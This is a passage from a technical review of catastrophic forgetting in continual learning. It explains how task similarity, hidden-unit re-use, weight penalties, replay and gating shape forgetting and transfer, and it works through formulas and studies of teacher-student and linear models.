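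A long sequence of different tasks, each seen once, offers no such guarantee. Evron and colleagues construct a sequence in which each task's solutions form a line. Each line is tilted only slightly from the one before, but over the whole sequence the lines turn through a right angle. Because the tilts are small, each round corrects the weights only slightly, and they stay far from w*. Most of the tasks come early in the turn, so their lines are almost perpendicular to the last one. As the number of tasks grows, average forgetting approaches 1, the maximum possible under their assumptions. A gradual change of task can therefore make the model forget the early tasks almost completely, even though no two neighbouring tasks would cause much forgetting on their own.

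### The same factors in a network's features

The algebra also holds if x is a list of features that a network has already learned, and the weights are those of its head. Ramasesh and colleagues used this fact to interpret their experiments. They had traced forgetting mainly to the layers near the output, so in their model the network learns task A normally, after which the features stay fixed and only the head trains on B. One step of training on B changes the output for an input x by

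Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′).

The sum runs over B's training examples x′, η is the step size, and Θ(x, x′) is the feature overlap defined earlier. The last term is the rate at which the error on x′ changes with the output for x′. With squared error, this rate is proportional to the gap between that output and the right answer, so each example from B shifts the output for x in proportion to both the overlap and the gap, as in the one-example model.

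Their lemma turns this equation into a limit on the size of the change:

|Δf(x)| ≤ η · ‖Θ(x)‖ · ‖∂L/∂f‖.

Here Θ(x) is the vector of overlaps between x and every example in B, ∂L/∂f is the matching vector of error terms, and the double bars denote a vector's length. If an input from A shares no features with B, Θ(x) has zero length and the output cannot change. Forgetting therefore requires overlap, but overlap is not sufficient, as Ramasesh and colleagues point out, because identical tasks overlap strongly and cause no forgetting.

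These arguments account for the two ends of the similarity curve but not the part between them, because the lemma gives only an upper limit on the change in a single step, and the actual change may be much smaller. The one-example model gives the rest of the curve. In this model, Θ(x₁, x₂) is cos θ, the error at the switch is sin θ · (w*·u), and the changes from all the steps add up to the product of the two.

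### Compatible and conflicting tasks

Doan, Bennani and colleagues concluded from a closely related equation that forgetting increases as tasks align (*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, 2020). They study lazy training through the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a theory in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model throughout training. Its features are the sensitivities of the output to every weight, measured at the start of training and assumed constant. The theory therefore covers small changes in all the layers, whereas a model with a trainable head and frozen features covers only changes in the head.

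For two tasks, their expression for the total squared change in A's outputs is

forgetting = ‖U Σ O M ỹ‖².

The list ỹ contains the errors on B when training switches from A to B. M turns those errors into changes along B's main feature directions, O maps these changes onto A's main feature directions, and UΣ converts them into changes in A's outputs. O is the NTK overlap matrix, and its singular values (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its inputs) are the cosines of the principal angles. Forgetting again depends on both overlap and remaining error, and Doan and colleagues note that there is no forgetting if ỹ is zero.

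Their conclusion about alignment rests on a simpler upper limit, the square of the largest cosine times the remaining error. If the remaining error stays the same, more alignment raises this limit, but when one w* solves both tasks, the remaining error shrinks as the tasks align. Evron and colleagues show how loose the limit can be with an example in which task A has one input and task B has that input plus a second one perpendicular to it. The answers are consistent, so the model forgets nothing, but the limit is 1/4. For two tasks without weight decay, the two groups agree on the exact formula apart from a factor of ½, but they disagree about what the upper limit implies.

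Doan and colleagues are nevertheless right about tasks that conflict. If the right answer in the one-example model is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, the error on B at the switch has size 1 + cos θ, which grows as the inputs become more alike. Forgetting is cos²θ · (1 + cos θ)², which rises from 0 at 90° to about 1.5 at 45° and 4 at 0°, with no peak in between. Some w* still solves both tasks at every angle above 0°, but its length is 1/sin(θ/2), which is 2.6 at 45°, 7.7 at 15° and grows without limit as the angle approaches 0°. The peak in the table therefore depends on the assumption that w* has a bounded length, which means that similar inputs can have only slightly different answers.

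Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, separate input similarity from weight similarity in a linear teacher-student model. Task A's inputs are non-zero in one block of entries and task B's in another, partly overlapping block. Input similarity depends on s, the fraction of entries the blocks share. Weight similarity, q, is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' weight vectors. They found that the student can avoid catastrophic forgetting when input similarity is small and weight similarity is large.

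By the end of training, the student has replaced the first teacher's weights with the second's on the common entries and kept what it learned from A elsewhere. If the teachers have equal length and their similarity is spread evenly over the entries, the final error on A is proportional to s(1 − q). Forgetting rises steadily with s and falls steadily with q, so neither produces a peak alone. A peak appears if they rise together. If q equals s, for example, forgetting is proportional to s(1 − s), which is largest at s = 1/2. With a single teacher for both tasks, the model forgets nothing. Evron and colleagues observe that this follows from the assumptions about the inputs, because the blocks either share a direction completely or not at all, so every principal angle is 0° or 90°.

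In Asanuma and colleagues' analysis, the error on A could also rise sharply at the start of training on B and then partly fall as training continued, an effect they call overshoot.

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, expresses the frozen-feature case in one formula. If Δ is the total change in the head's weights during training on B, then

forgetting = ½ Δᵀ Σ_A Δ,

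where Σ_A is a table of the average products of every pair of features over A's inputs. A change in a direction that A's inputs never activate costs nothing, and a change in a direction they activate strongly costs a lot. In the one-example model this gives half the earlier result, because Störk defines the error as half the squared difference. The formula is exact when the features are fixed. It matched the measured forgetting to the limits of computer arithmetic in 160 random pairs of tasks, and the correlation was 0.999 on a sequence of tasks with handwritten digits and fixed random features.

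Störk also varied how many feature directions two conflicting tasks shared. Forgetting rose linearly from 0 with no shared directions to 2.0 with all of them shared, again without a peak. Even the best compromise between the two tasks left a total error of half the forgetting, or 1.0 at full overlap. In another test, ordinary training on B raised the error on A by 13.94. A method that blocked changes in A's active directions kept A intact but left an error of 13.94 on B. For conflicting tasks, protecting A only shifts the error to B. For compatible tasks, the same method can avoid the error altogether, since in the one-example model it would move the weights along u to w*.

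### What frozen features leave out

The formula becomes much less reliable when the features change. Störk trained all the layers of networks of different depths and compared predicted and measured forgetting. The correlation was 0.93 to 0.95 for a shallow network at small to moderate step sizes, but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for deeper ones. It rose to 1.00 when Störk replaced Σ_A with the curvature of A's error, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. This correction uses the weights at the end of training on B, so it cannot forecast forgetting. It is also a mathematical identity, so the perfect fit mainly confirms that the calculation was accurate.

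The frozen-feature models also take the angle between two tasks as given. In a real network, the angle depends on the features the network learned on the first task, as Ramasesh and colleagues' experiments with the "other" category showed. These models can therefore describe the effects of an angle but not how training produces it.

The linear model also doesn't explain forgetting in networks with a separate head for each task. If such a network's features were completely frozen, training on B could not make it forget A. The student network of Lee and colleagues has separate heads and still forgets, so its peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity must come from changes in its hidden units during training on B.

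## How hidden units are re-used or newly recruited

Lee and colleagues found the peak in 2021 in a student network with only two hidden units, few enough to follow individually. In 2022, the same researchers and two others traced the peak to a conflict between learning task B by adapting the hidden unit that already solves task A and learning it by recruiting an unused unit.

### The student and its teachers

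The student's answer on a task is

ŷ = h₁ g(λ₁) + h₂ g(λ₂), with λ_k = w_k·x / √D.

The input x is a list of D random numbers, w_k holds the weights leading into hidden unit k, and h₁ and h₂ are the weights in that task's head. The function g is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. Teacher A outputs g(ρ), where ρ = w_A·x / √D, and teacher B outputs g(η), where η = w_B·x / √D. Lee and colleagues varied the tasks' similarity, V (the cosine of the angle between w_A and w_B), from 0 to 1. Negative values would add nothing, because reversing a teacher's weights only flips the sign of its output, and the student's head can flip it back.

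Let Δ be the student's answer minus the teacher's. Each training step then changes the weights by

change in w_k = −(α/√D) · h_k · g′(λ_k) · Δ · x,

change in h_k = −(α/D) · g(λ_k) · Δ,

where α is the step size and g′ is the slope of g. Both changes are proportional to the error. The change in a hidden unit is also proportional to h_k, its weight in the head of the current task. A unit whose weight in B's head is zero therefore stays exactly as it was while the student trains on B, and much of the explanation of the peak depends on this.

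### Predicting the error from eleven numbers

With 10,000 inputs, the student has 20,000 weights leading into its hidden units, but its errors depend on only eleven changing numbers. Seven are overlaps. The overlap of two lists of weights is their dot product divided by D. The seven are the overlaps of each hidden unit with itself (its squared length), of the two units with each other, and of each unit with each teacher. The other four numbers are the head weights.

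These few numbers are enough because the inputs are normally distributed. The quantities λ₁, λ₂, ρ and η are therefore also normally distributed, with a mean of zero, and their joint distribution depends only on the average product of each pair. The average product of λ₁ and ρ is the overlap of w₁ and w_A, and the same holds for every other pair. The student's error is an average over this joint distribution, so it depends only on the overlaps and the head weights.

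The overlaps also determine their own future. Taking the dot product of w_A with the change in w_k shows how far one training step moves the overlap of unit k with teacher A, r_k. Each step moves it by an amount proportional to 1/D, so over D steps the randomness of individual inputs averages out, leaving

dr_k/dτ = −α h_k ⟨g′(λ_k) Δ ρ⟩,

where τ is the number of steps divided by D and the angle brackets denote an average over inputs. For this choice of g the average has an exact formula in terms of the overlaps and head weights. Similar equations hold for the other overlaps and for the heads, so a computer can trace the whole of training without simulating a single input. The equations are exact for infinitely many inputs, and at 10,000 inputs the simulated networks deviated from them by less than 0.01.

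One special case recurs in the rest of the argument. If a single hidden unit of length 1, with a head weight of 1, has overlap r with teacher A, then

error on A = 1/3 − (2/π) · arcsin(r/2).

The error is 0 when the unit matches the teacher (r = 1) and 1/3 when the two are at right angles (r = 0).

### Forgetting and transfer in the two-unit student

Lee and colleagues trained the student on teacher A for a million steps and then switched to teacher B.

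- **V = 0.** The error on A did not change for a while and then rose modestly.
- **Intermediate V.** Forgetting was much greater than at either end.
- **V = 1.** The error on A rose quickly right after the switch, but the student recovered and the error levelled off at a relatively low value.

Even identical tasks cause some forgetting because B's new head starts from small random weights. The student's first answers on B are therefore wrong even though its hidden unit is right, and gradient descent changes the unit as well as the head. This is probably also why Ramasesh and colleagues could reduce forgetting in image classifiers by training the new head alone for a while.

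The shape of the curve depends on when forgetting is measured. In simulations with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, forgetting at first peaked at intermediate similarity. By 50,000 steps after the switch, it instead decreased steadily as similarity increased. The results also depend on the student having learned A well. When Lee and colleagues switched tasks early, the most similar tasks no longer caused the fastest initial forgetting, and for a time the student improved on both tasks at once.

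Similarity had opposite effects on transfer early and late in training. Just after the switch, the student learned B faster the more similar the teachers were. Its error then reached a plateau at every value of V, and only students whose two tasks were close to unrelated left the plateau and learned B almost perfectly. The others remained stuck for as long as Lee and colleagues followed them, although they would have learned B easily from random weights. When the teachers are at right angles, a student that has learned A is in much the same position for learning B as an untrained one. A student that has learned a correlated teacher starts B from a poor position, which makes it improve quickly at first and then stall for a long time.

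Lee and colleagues suggested that correlated teachers make it harder for the student to devote one unit to each, much as two recorded voices are harder to separate when they are similar. They did not work out how this happens.

### Two ways to learn the second task

*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism for the peak in forgetting at intermediate task similarity. The title refers to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark that people who have only a hammer are tempted to treat everything as a nail.

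After training on A, one hidden unit is specialized, meaning that it points almost exactly along teacher A's weights and produces nearly all of the student's output. The other unit is idle, with weights close to zero. The student could learn B without forgetting any of A if training left the specialized unit alone and turned the idle unit towards teacher B. Lee and colleagues call this node activation. The alternative is node re-use, in which the specialized unit turns towards teacher B. Since A's head still reads from that unit, re-use changes the student's output on A.

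Gradient descent leads to re-use of the specialized unit when the tasks are similar and to activation of the idle unit when they are not. At the switch to task B, both weights in B's head are close to zero. Each then grows at a rate proportional to the average product of its unit's output and teacher B's answer. This average is (2/π) · arcsin(V/2) for the specialized unit, which rises with similarity, and close to zero for the idle unit at every value of V. Because a hidden unit changes in proportion to its head weight, the specialized unit starts to change sooner when the teachers are more alike.

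The damage from re-use has the opposite trend. If the specialized unit turned all the way to teacher B, its overlap with teacher A would be V, and the error on A would be 1/3 − (2/π) · arcsin(V/2). The table compares the two quantities, for a unit of length 1 with a weight of 1 in A's head.

| Similarity, V | Initial pull towards re-use | Error on A after complete re-use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
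| 0.25 | 0.080 | 0.254 |
| 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.172 |
| 0.75 | 0.245 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0 |

Re-using the specialized unit would be very damaging when the tasks are unrelated, but the student has no pull towards it. When the tasks are identical, re-use is likely but harmless. At intermediate similarity, the student re-uses the unit to some extent, and this does significant damage. The two columns always add up to 1/3, much as overlap and remaining error add up to 1 in the linear model. The product of the columns is largest at V ≈ 0.52, but this is only a rough guide to where forgetting peaks, because the pull changes as soon as the units start to move.

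### Following the units after the switch

Lee and colleagues checked this account by solving the equations for a student that switched tasks after 1.5 million steps. Before the switch, one unit had a squared length close to 1 and was almost fully aligned with teacher A, while the other was nearly inactive.

When the tasks were identical, the specialized unit moved for a while after the switch and then returned to its old position, and the idle unit stayed mostly idle. When the tasks were unrelated, the specialized unit barely moved and soon returned, while the idle unit grew to full length and aligned with teacher B. At intermediate similarity, both units moved, the specialized unit did not return, and both contributed to the solution to B.

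The speed of these movements also matched the account. The more similar the tasks, the faster the specialized unit's length changed right after the switch, and the more slowly the idle unit's length grew. Lee and colleagues separately computed the error on A that complete re-use would cause. This error was highest for unrelated teachers and fell steadily as similarity increased, as in the table.

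This is strong evidence about the two-unit student, because the equations describe its training almost exactly and it has no other units that could be involved. It does not establish that larger networks forget for the same reason.

### Unit importance in an image classifier

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained a network with eight hidden units to tell two kinds of item apart. For the second task, they blended those pictures and their labels with pictures and labels from two other categories, as Ramasesh and colleagues had done with photographs. At a mixing fraction of 0, the second task used only the new pictures, and at 1 it repeated the first task. Forgetting was again worst at intermediate fractions.

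There is no teacher here to compare the units with, so the researchers measured each unit's importance by silencing it and recording how much the test error rose. At the switch between tasks, one or two of the eight units accounted for most of the importance, so the network did specialize. They then multiplied each unit's importance for the first task, measured at the switch, by its importance for the second, measured at the end, and added up the eight products. The total is high when the same units matter for both tasks, which suggests re-use, while a low total suggests that the network recruited other units.

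The total generally rose with the mixing fraction. It varied widely between networks, but when Lee and colleagues sorted the results of 200 random starts into tenths, every tenth showed the same upward trend.

The trend matches the account's prediction, but it is weaker evidence than the equations provide for the two-unit student. As the fraction approaches 1, the second task becomes the same as the first, so almost any theory of forgetting would predict that the same units matter for both. The scores also can't show that partial re-use causes the forgetting at intermediate fractions. Even at a fraction of 0 the tasks are still related, because all pictures of clothing share features such as edges.

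Lee and colleagues expect that in other networks the trade-off may involve clusters of units or whole sub-networks instead of single units. They left this for later work.

### Elastic weight consolidation

If re-use causes the peak, then preventing it should remove the peak. Elastic weight consolidation comes close to such a test. During training on B, it minimizes

error on B + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

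where θ_i is a weight, θ*_i is its value at the end of training on A, and F_i estimates how much the network's performance on A depends on it. The strength λ sets how heavily changes count. Suppose λ is 100 and a weight moves by 0.1. The penalty is 0.5 if F_i is 1, as it might be in the specialized unit, and 0.0005 if F_i is 0.001, as it might be in the idle one. The idle unit can therefore move almost freely.

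Lee and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Forgetting generally fell as the strength rose, and the more similar the tasks were, the stronger the penalty had to be to have an effect. This fits the account, since the penalty has to overcome the pull towards re-use, which grows with similarity. At 10,000, the error on A followed nearly the same course at every similarity except when the tasks were identical, so the hump had disappeared. The penalty affected identical tasks less because a student that trains twice on the same task does not need the idle unit that the penalty favours recruiting.

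At that strength, the method effectively freezes the specialized unit, and the student learns B from scratch with the other. The student then gains almost nothing from what the tasks share, and its error on A stops improving.

Ramasesh and colleagues found instead that elastic weight consolidation led the two tasks to share directions of activity in image classifiers. Network size may explain the discrepancy. In a two-unit student, one frozen unit cannot reproduce a different teacher, so the student has to recruit the other. A classifier with hundreds of frozen features can often distinguish new categories by recombining the old features.

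### Replay of old examples

Replay did not remove the peak in forgetting. Lee and colleagues inserted one example from teacher A at intervals of 100, 10, 2 and 1 steps while the student was learning B. More frequent replay reduced forgetting, and for identical or unrelated tasks the student kept improving at A. At intermediate similarity, the error on A remained high even when the student saw old examples throughout.

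The most frequent replay was far better than elastic weight consolidation (at a strength of 1,000) at both ends of the similarity scale. Elastic weight consolidation was better for a range of intermediate similarities, but it nearly halted progress on A.

A student can learn two moderately similar tasks together, but having already learned A gets in the way. Lee and colleagues tested this by resetting the student to new random weights at the switch and training it on a mixture of both tasks. For moderately similar tasks, the reset student did better on both A and B than one that continued from the solution to A. For identical or unrelated tasks, it did worse. They call this effect catastrophic slowing, and it resembles their earlier finding that similarity can leave a student stuck on B when an untrained one would have learned it.

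In *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory*, Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco (2024) found that the timing of replay matters a great deal. They used the same kind of student and teachers. The student first learned A almost perfectly, then trained for another 25 steps per input entry, with each example drawn from either task. They used the equations for the overlaps to search for the sequence of tasks that minimized the final average error on the two tasks.

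The best sequences began with B alone and mixed in examples from A roughly when the error on B had fallen to the level of the error on A. A simplified version, which kept the initial period on B and put the later examples in random order, did almost as well. Spreading the same proportion of examples from A at random over the whole period did worse.

Without replay, Mori and colleagues reproduced the usual peak in error at intermediate similarity. With the best sequences the curve turned upside down, and error was lowest at intermediate similarity, around V = 0.3. Two separate costs explain the new shape. When the tasks have little in common, the student needs longer to learn B, which leaves less time to revise A. When they are very similar, each hidden unit does end up with its own teacher, but the heads are slow to stop using the wrong one. Mori and colleagues derived the time this takes,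 in steps per input entry:

time = 3π / [α(π − 6 arcsin(V/2))].

With a step size of 1, this learning time is 3 at V = 0, about 4 at V = 0.3 and about 28 at V = 0.9, which is longer than the time available. It equals 1 divided by the product of the step size and the error after complete re-use in the table above, so the heads take longer to distinguish the two units when confusing them causes less error.

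These results conflict with the claim that replay cannot help at intermediate similarity, at least when the old examples come at the right time. But the experiments differ in more than timing. Mori and colleagues scored the average error on both tasks after a short period, while Lee and colleagues followed the error on A through millions of steps, and by default used a student with four hidden units and a smaller step size. It is therefore unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the order of the examples.

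Mori and colleagues also tested the simplified schedule on blended Fashion-MNIST images, with 10,000 examples of the first task and between 500 and 8,000 of the second. Training without replay worked best when the second task had few examples, and evenly mixed replay became competitive as that number grew. The simplified schedule did best overall across these sizes.

### What the account assumes

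The re-use account needs a specialized unit, spare capacity and a separate head for each task.

Lee and colleagues recognized in 2022 that their explanation would probably fail without specialization, but reported that the student had specialized in every variation they tried. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) later found in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* that specialization depends on the starting weights, most strongly on how unequal the weights in the first task's head are. If they are very unequal, one unit learns teacher A and the other stays idle. If they are equal, both units learn A, leaving no idle unit to recruit. Training on B then re-uses both units, and forgetting falls steadily as the tasks become more similar instead of peaking at intermediate similarity.

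The peak can also vanish in a student that has specialized, if B's head starts with large and unequal weights. The training equations suggest this is because a unit changes in proportion to its weight in B's head. If the specialized unit happens to have the large starting weight, it starts changing immediately, even when the tasks have little in common. Jarvis and colleagues found qualitatively similar results on a task built from handwritten digits.

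Specialization also determines whether elastic weight consolidation works. Jarvis and colleagues tested it on moderately similar tasks. When the student had specialized while learning the first task, A, penalty strengths of 0.0001 and 0.01 (on their own scale) gave low error on both tasks. When it had not, both units were equally important for A, so the penalty could not protect one and leave the other free to learn B. A strength of 1 prevented forgetting but also prevented the student from learning B, while a strength of 0.000001 allowed catastrophic forgetting.

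A student with only one hidden unit could learn B perfectly only by aligning that unit fully with teacher B. Its error on A would then match the last column of the table, which is highest for unrelated tasks and falls steadily to zero as the tasks become more similar. The two-unit student forgets little when the tasks are unrelated only because it can use its other unit to learn B.

Separate heads are just as important in this set-up, because both teachers label the same kind of random input. With a single shared head, the student would have to give two different answers to the same input whenever V is below 1. Learning B perfectly would mean copying teacher B, however many hidden units the student had, and the error on A would again follow the last column of the table. A shared head may be less damaging when the tasks have different inputs, such as photographs of different things, because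 units recruited for B might then stay inactive on inputs from A.

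## Similar features and similar outputs have different effects

When each teacher has a single hidden unit, two tasks can differ only in their features. To vary the readout as well, Lee and colleagues used teachers with 250 hidden units and a student with 1,000. Teachers this wide can combine the same features in different ways. They set feature similarity by blending the first teacher's hidden weights with random ones. Readout similarity was the overlap between the two teachers' head weights, and the student again had a separate head for each task. The equations for such wide networks are hard to analyse, so the researchers used simulations, averaged over 50 random starts.

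At its highest point after the switch to the new task, forgetting was mildest when the tasks had unrelated features and identical readouts, and worst in a narrow band where the tasks were very similar overall but not identical. At the end of training, identical tasks caused the least forgetting and moderately similar ones the most. A new task that differs only slightly from the old one can cause a large error at first, which further training then corrects.

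For a given sum of feature and readout similarity, forgetting was worst when the two were about equal. Tasks with a similarity of 0.5 on both scales should therefore cause more forgetting than tasks with identical features and unrelated readouts. When only one similarity varied, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate value. If the readouts were unrelated, this peak flattened as training on B continued, and the student eventually forgot very little of A when the features were nearly the same.

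Readout similarity affected transfer even when the features were identical, although B's new head always started from random weights. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the features the student learns during task A. If teacher A gives one of its hidden units a head weight of zero, that unit never influences teacher A's answers, so the student does not learn it. If teacher B relies on that unit, the student has to learn it during task B, even though both teachers have the same hidden weights. Consistent with this, the student's hidden weights moved further during task B when the readouts were less similar.

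### A linear model with hidden factors

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived formulas for the effect of each similarity in a linear network. A short list of random numbers, s, generates both the input and the right answer:

x = M s, y = R s.

For photographs of fruit, the hidden factors in s might be size and ripeness. M would determine how they appear in the pixels, and R might turn them into a price. Each task has its own M and R. Feature similarity, ρ_f, is the correlation between the entries of the two M matrices, and readout similarity, ρ_r, is the correlation between the entries of the two R matrices. Both tasks share one set of weights, and there are many more inputs than hidden factors.

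Suppose the network has learned A perfectly. For an input from B, it outputs ρ_f · R_A s, a weakened version of the answer that A would require, while the right answer is R_B s. If errors are scaled so that an untrained network has an error of 1, then

error on B at the switch = 1 − 2ρ_f ρ_r + ρ_f².

Hiratani defines transfer as the fall in error on B that comes from learning A, before any training on B:

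transfer = ρ_f (2ρ_r − ρ_f).

Training on B removes the remaining error by changing the weights. The outputs for A's inputs shift by a fraction ρ_f of the correction, so after squaring,

forgetting = ρ_f² (1 − 2ρ_f ρ_r + ρ_f²).

As in the one-example model, forgetting is the overlap multiplied by the remaining error. Feature similarity affects both factors, but readout similarity affects only the remaining error. The table gives forgetting, with transfer in brackets.

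| | Readout similarity 0 | Readout similarity 0.5 | Readout similarity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Feature similarity 0.5 | 0.31 (−0.25) | 0.19 (0.25) | 0.06 (0.75) |
| Feature similarity 1 | 2 (−1) | 1 (0) | 0 (1) |

The worst combination is identical features with unrelated readouts. After learning B, the network's error on A is twice that of an untrained network, because it responds to A's inputs as strongly as before but with B's answers. Learning A also doubles its initial error on B. With unrelated features, the network forgets nothing, whatever the readouts, but learning A doesn't help it with B. Slightly similar features with identical readouts give good transfer with little forgetting. At a feature similarity of 0.3, transfer is 0.51 and forgetting is 0.04.

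For a given readout similarity, transfer is greatest when feature similarity has the same value. Beyond that point, more feature similarity reduces transfer because the network applies the old answers too strongly.

Forgetting peaks at intermediate feature similarity only if the readouts are almost the same. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows that the readout similarity, ρ_r, must be above about 0.94. Below that, forgetting keeps rising until the features are identical. If feature and readout similarity both equal ρ, however, forgetting is ρ²(1 − ρ²), which peaks at 0.25 when ρ is about 0.71. This is four times the peak for identical readouts. Blending photographs, as Ramasesh and colleagues did, also changes both similarities, though not necessarily at the same rate.

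Hiratani tested these predictions by training a non-linear network with one hidden layer to output a random transformation of a handwritten digit's four-bit binary code. Changing the transformation altered the readout, and scrambling some of the pixels altered the features. As predicted, a new transformation with the same pixels made the network worse than an untrained one on both measures, while scrambled pixels with the same transformation left performance on task A largely intact. Forgetting also peaked at intermediate feature similarity when the readouts were nearly identical, but this peak disappeared after long training. Hiratani points out that the common benchmark of scrambling images therefore tests a relatively harmless kind of change.

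### Gating and weight penalties

Activity gating switches off a random selection of inputs for each task, so tasks use partly different inputs. In Hiratani's model, keeping a fraction α of the inputs has the same effect as multiplying feature similarity by α. Keeping half of them moves tasks with identical features from the bottom row of the table to the middle row. If the readouts of these tasks are unrelated, forgetting falls from 2 to 0.31. If the tasks are identical, forgetting rises from 0 to 0.06 and transfer falls from 1 to 0.75. If every combination of similarities is equally likely, keeping three quarters of the inputs gives the best average transfer and also reduces average forgetting. Stronger gating reduces forgetting further but also reduces transfer.

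A brief test before training on B can reduce this trade-off. The network tries B with A's gates and is more likely to keep them if the error is low. In the model, this adaptive gating improved average transfer with only a small loss of retention. Two related methods, letting only some of the weights change and silencing weak inputs, had no effect on either measure. Hiratani suggests this may be because the network is overparameterized, so the remaining weights are more than enough to learn the task.

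Penalties on weight changes vary more in their effects. Penalizing all changes equally affects transfer exactly as gating does, but a strong penalty also stops the network from learning the tasks properly, so an intermediate strength is best for retention. A better penalty, based on the Fisher information, counts a change only to the extent that it alters the outputs for A's inputs. The network then learns B through directions that A does not use, like the move along u in the one-example model. This leaves transfer unchanged and keeps forgetting close to zero unless the features are nearly identical. The remaining forgetting is of the order of

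(number of hidden factors) / [(number of inputs) × (1 − ρ_f²)].

With 30 factors and 3,000 inputs, this is 0.05 at a feature similarity of 0.9 and 0.5 at 0.99. If the features are identical, B has no separate directions to use.

Elastic weight consolidation simplifies this penalty by treating each weight separately. In the linear model, this made the method much more sensitive to task similarity and to the strength of the penalty. In the digit experiment, the method did nearly as well as one with a more complete penalty, which Hiratani attributes to the sparse activity of the hidden units.

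### Measuring the conflict between any two tasks

In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024) developed measures that apply to any two sets of training examples, without assuming random inputs. They used methods from statistical physics to average over all the weights that fit the current task, favouring those closest to the weights from the previous task. Their results for a single shared head assume extremely wide networks, whose hidden weights barely change.

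Shan and colleagues first find the rule vector of each task, which is the set of head weights the network would learn from that task alone. They then calculate two quantities. The relevant-feature similarity, γ_RF, measures how far the rule vectors lie in feature directions that both tasks use. The rule similarity, γ_rule, measures how well the two vectors agree within those directions. In a simplified version of the theory with fixed features,

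forgetting = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule).

Forgetting here is the error on A's training examples after training on B, divided by the error of a network that always outputs zero. It is 0.1 when γ_RF is 0.8 and γ_rule is 0.75, and also when γ_RF is 0.05 and γ_rule is 0. It is 1.6 when γ_RF is 0.8 and γ_rule is 0, because the tasks then use the same features in different ways. For identical features, the formula matches Hiratani's, since both give 2 for unrelated readouts and 0 for identical ones.

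To test the formula, the researchers built tasks from photographs with random labels. Targets were labelled +1 or −1, and distractors were labelled 0. The researchers varied how many photographs and targets the tasks shared, and how many of the shared targets had reversed labels. The formula predicted forgetting accurately. The general overlap between the two tasks' features had no effect once the researchers accounted for the other two measures. Comparing the tasks' inputs without their labels is therefore a poor way to predict forgetting.

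Two pairs of tasks that cause equal forgetting after one switch can differ greatly over a longer sequence. Shan and colleagues found that forgetting of the first task closely followed

F_max (1 − e^(−(t−1)/τ)),

where t is the number of tasks learned, τ sets how slowly forgetting builds up and F_max is its eventual level. Suppose forgetting after the second task is 0.05 in two sequences. If τ is 1, it levels off at 0.08, and if τ is 5, it levels off at 0.28. Among sequences with little forgetting at first, τ was small when the tasks were similar and large when they were dissimilar. Dissimilar tasks therefore do their damage slowly, but it goes on accumulating for longer.

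Depth also affected forgetting in two ways. Shan and colleagues compared networks with one to nine hidden layers on standard image benchmarks. Forgetting after one task switch fell steadily with depth because the tasks' relevant features overlapped less in deeper layers. But forgetting kept building up for longer in deep networks, and its eventual level changed much less with depth. In these benchmarks, scrambling more pixels increased forgetting because the tasks still shared relevant features but their rules had less in common.

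### Separate heads and the failure to learn new tasks

Extremely wide networks with separate heads can avoid forgetting by keeping their hidden weights fixed and training only a new head. Shan and colleagues therefore studied narrower networks with one hidden layer and a very strong penalty on changes to the hidden weights. The behaviour of these networks depends on the load, which is the number of training examples per task divided by the number of hidden units.

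Below a load of 1, the new head can fit all of B's examples by itself, so the hidden weights do not change and the network forgets nothing. Between 1 and a critical load, the hidden weights have to change, but only in directions that do not affect the output of A's head, so the network still remembers A perfectly. It also fits every training example from B, but its error on new examples from B becomes enormous because the hidden layer has not learned useful features for B and the new head compensates with extremely large weights. The researchers call this catastrophic anterograde interference, meaning that old learning blocks new learning. Above the critical load, the network suddenly begins to generalize on B and forgets part of A.

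The critical load is 1/γ_sim², where

γ_sim = γ_feature + cos(V_A, V_B) − ‖P_B V_A‖² / ‖V_A‖².

V_A and V_B are the rule vectors of tasks A and B, and γ_feature is the overlap between the two tasks' feature directions. P_B V_A is the part of A's rule vector that lies within B's feature directions. For identical tasks, all three terms and γ_sim are 1. γ_sim is close to 0 for unrelated tasks and −1 for tasks with the same features and opposite rules. If γ_sim is negative, the network never reaches the regime where it generalizes on B.

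In a network with 1,000 hidden units, scrambling 5% of the pixels in the handwritten digits gives a γ_sim of 0.81 and a critical load of 1.51, or 1,510 examples. With 3,000 examples per task, the network learns B and partly forgets A. Scrambling 15% lowers γ_sim to 0.56 and raises the critical load to 3.19, or 3,190 examples, so with 3,000 examples the network remembers A perfectly but fails on new examples from B. Small networks trained by gradient descent showed the same qualitative pattern.

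A network can thus score perfectly on the old task and fail completely on the new one, so measuring forgetting alone is not enough to judge a method. The failure results partly from the strong penalty. When Shan and colleagues weakened it for completely scrambled digits at a load of 3, they found a strength at which the network did about as well on each task as if it had learned that task alone. Its hidden layer then grouped the examples of both tasks by label, instead of only those of A.

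### Which features a network loses

Masip and colleagues followed individual features instead of whole tasks. In their model, a layer represents each feature by a direction in its activity, φ_i, and a task's readout, w, extracts an answer. A step of training on B changes each direction by

change in φ_i = −η ⟨(ŷ − y) f_i⟩ w,

where η is the step size, f_i is the feature's value, ŷ − y is the error on B and the angle brackets denote an average over B's examples. All the features that change therefore move along the same line, towards or away from B's readout.

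This can damage a feature in several ways. Its direction can shrink, which the researchers call fading, or it can turn towards the directions of other features, which makes it harder to read separately. They measure this crowding by the feature's share of capacity,

C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)².

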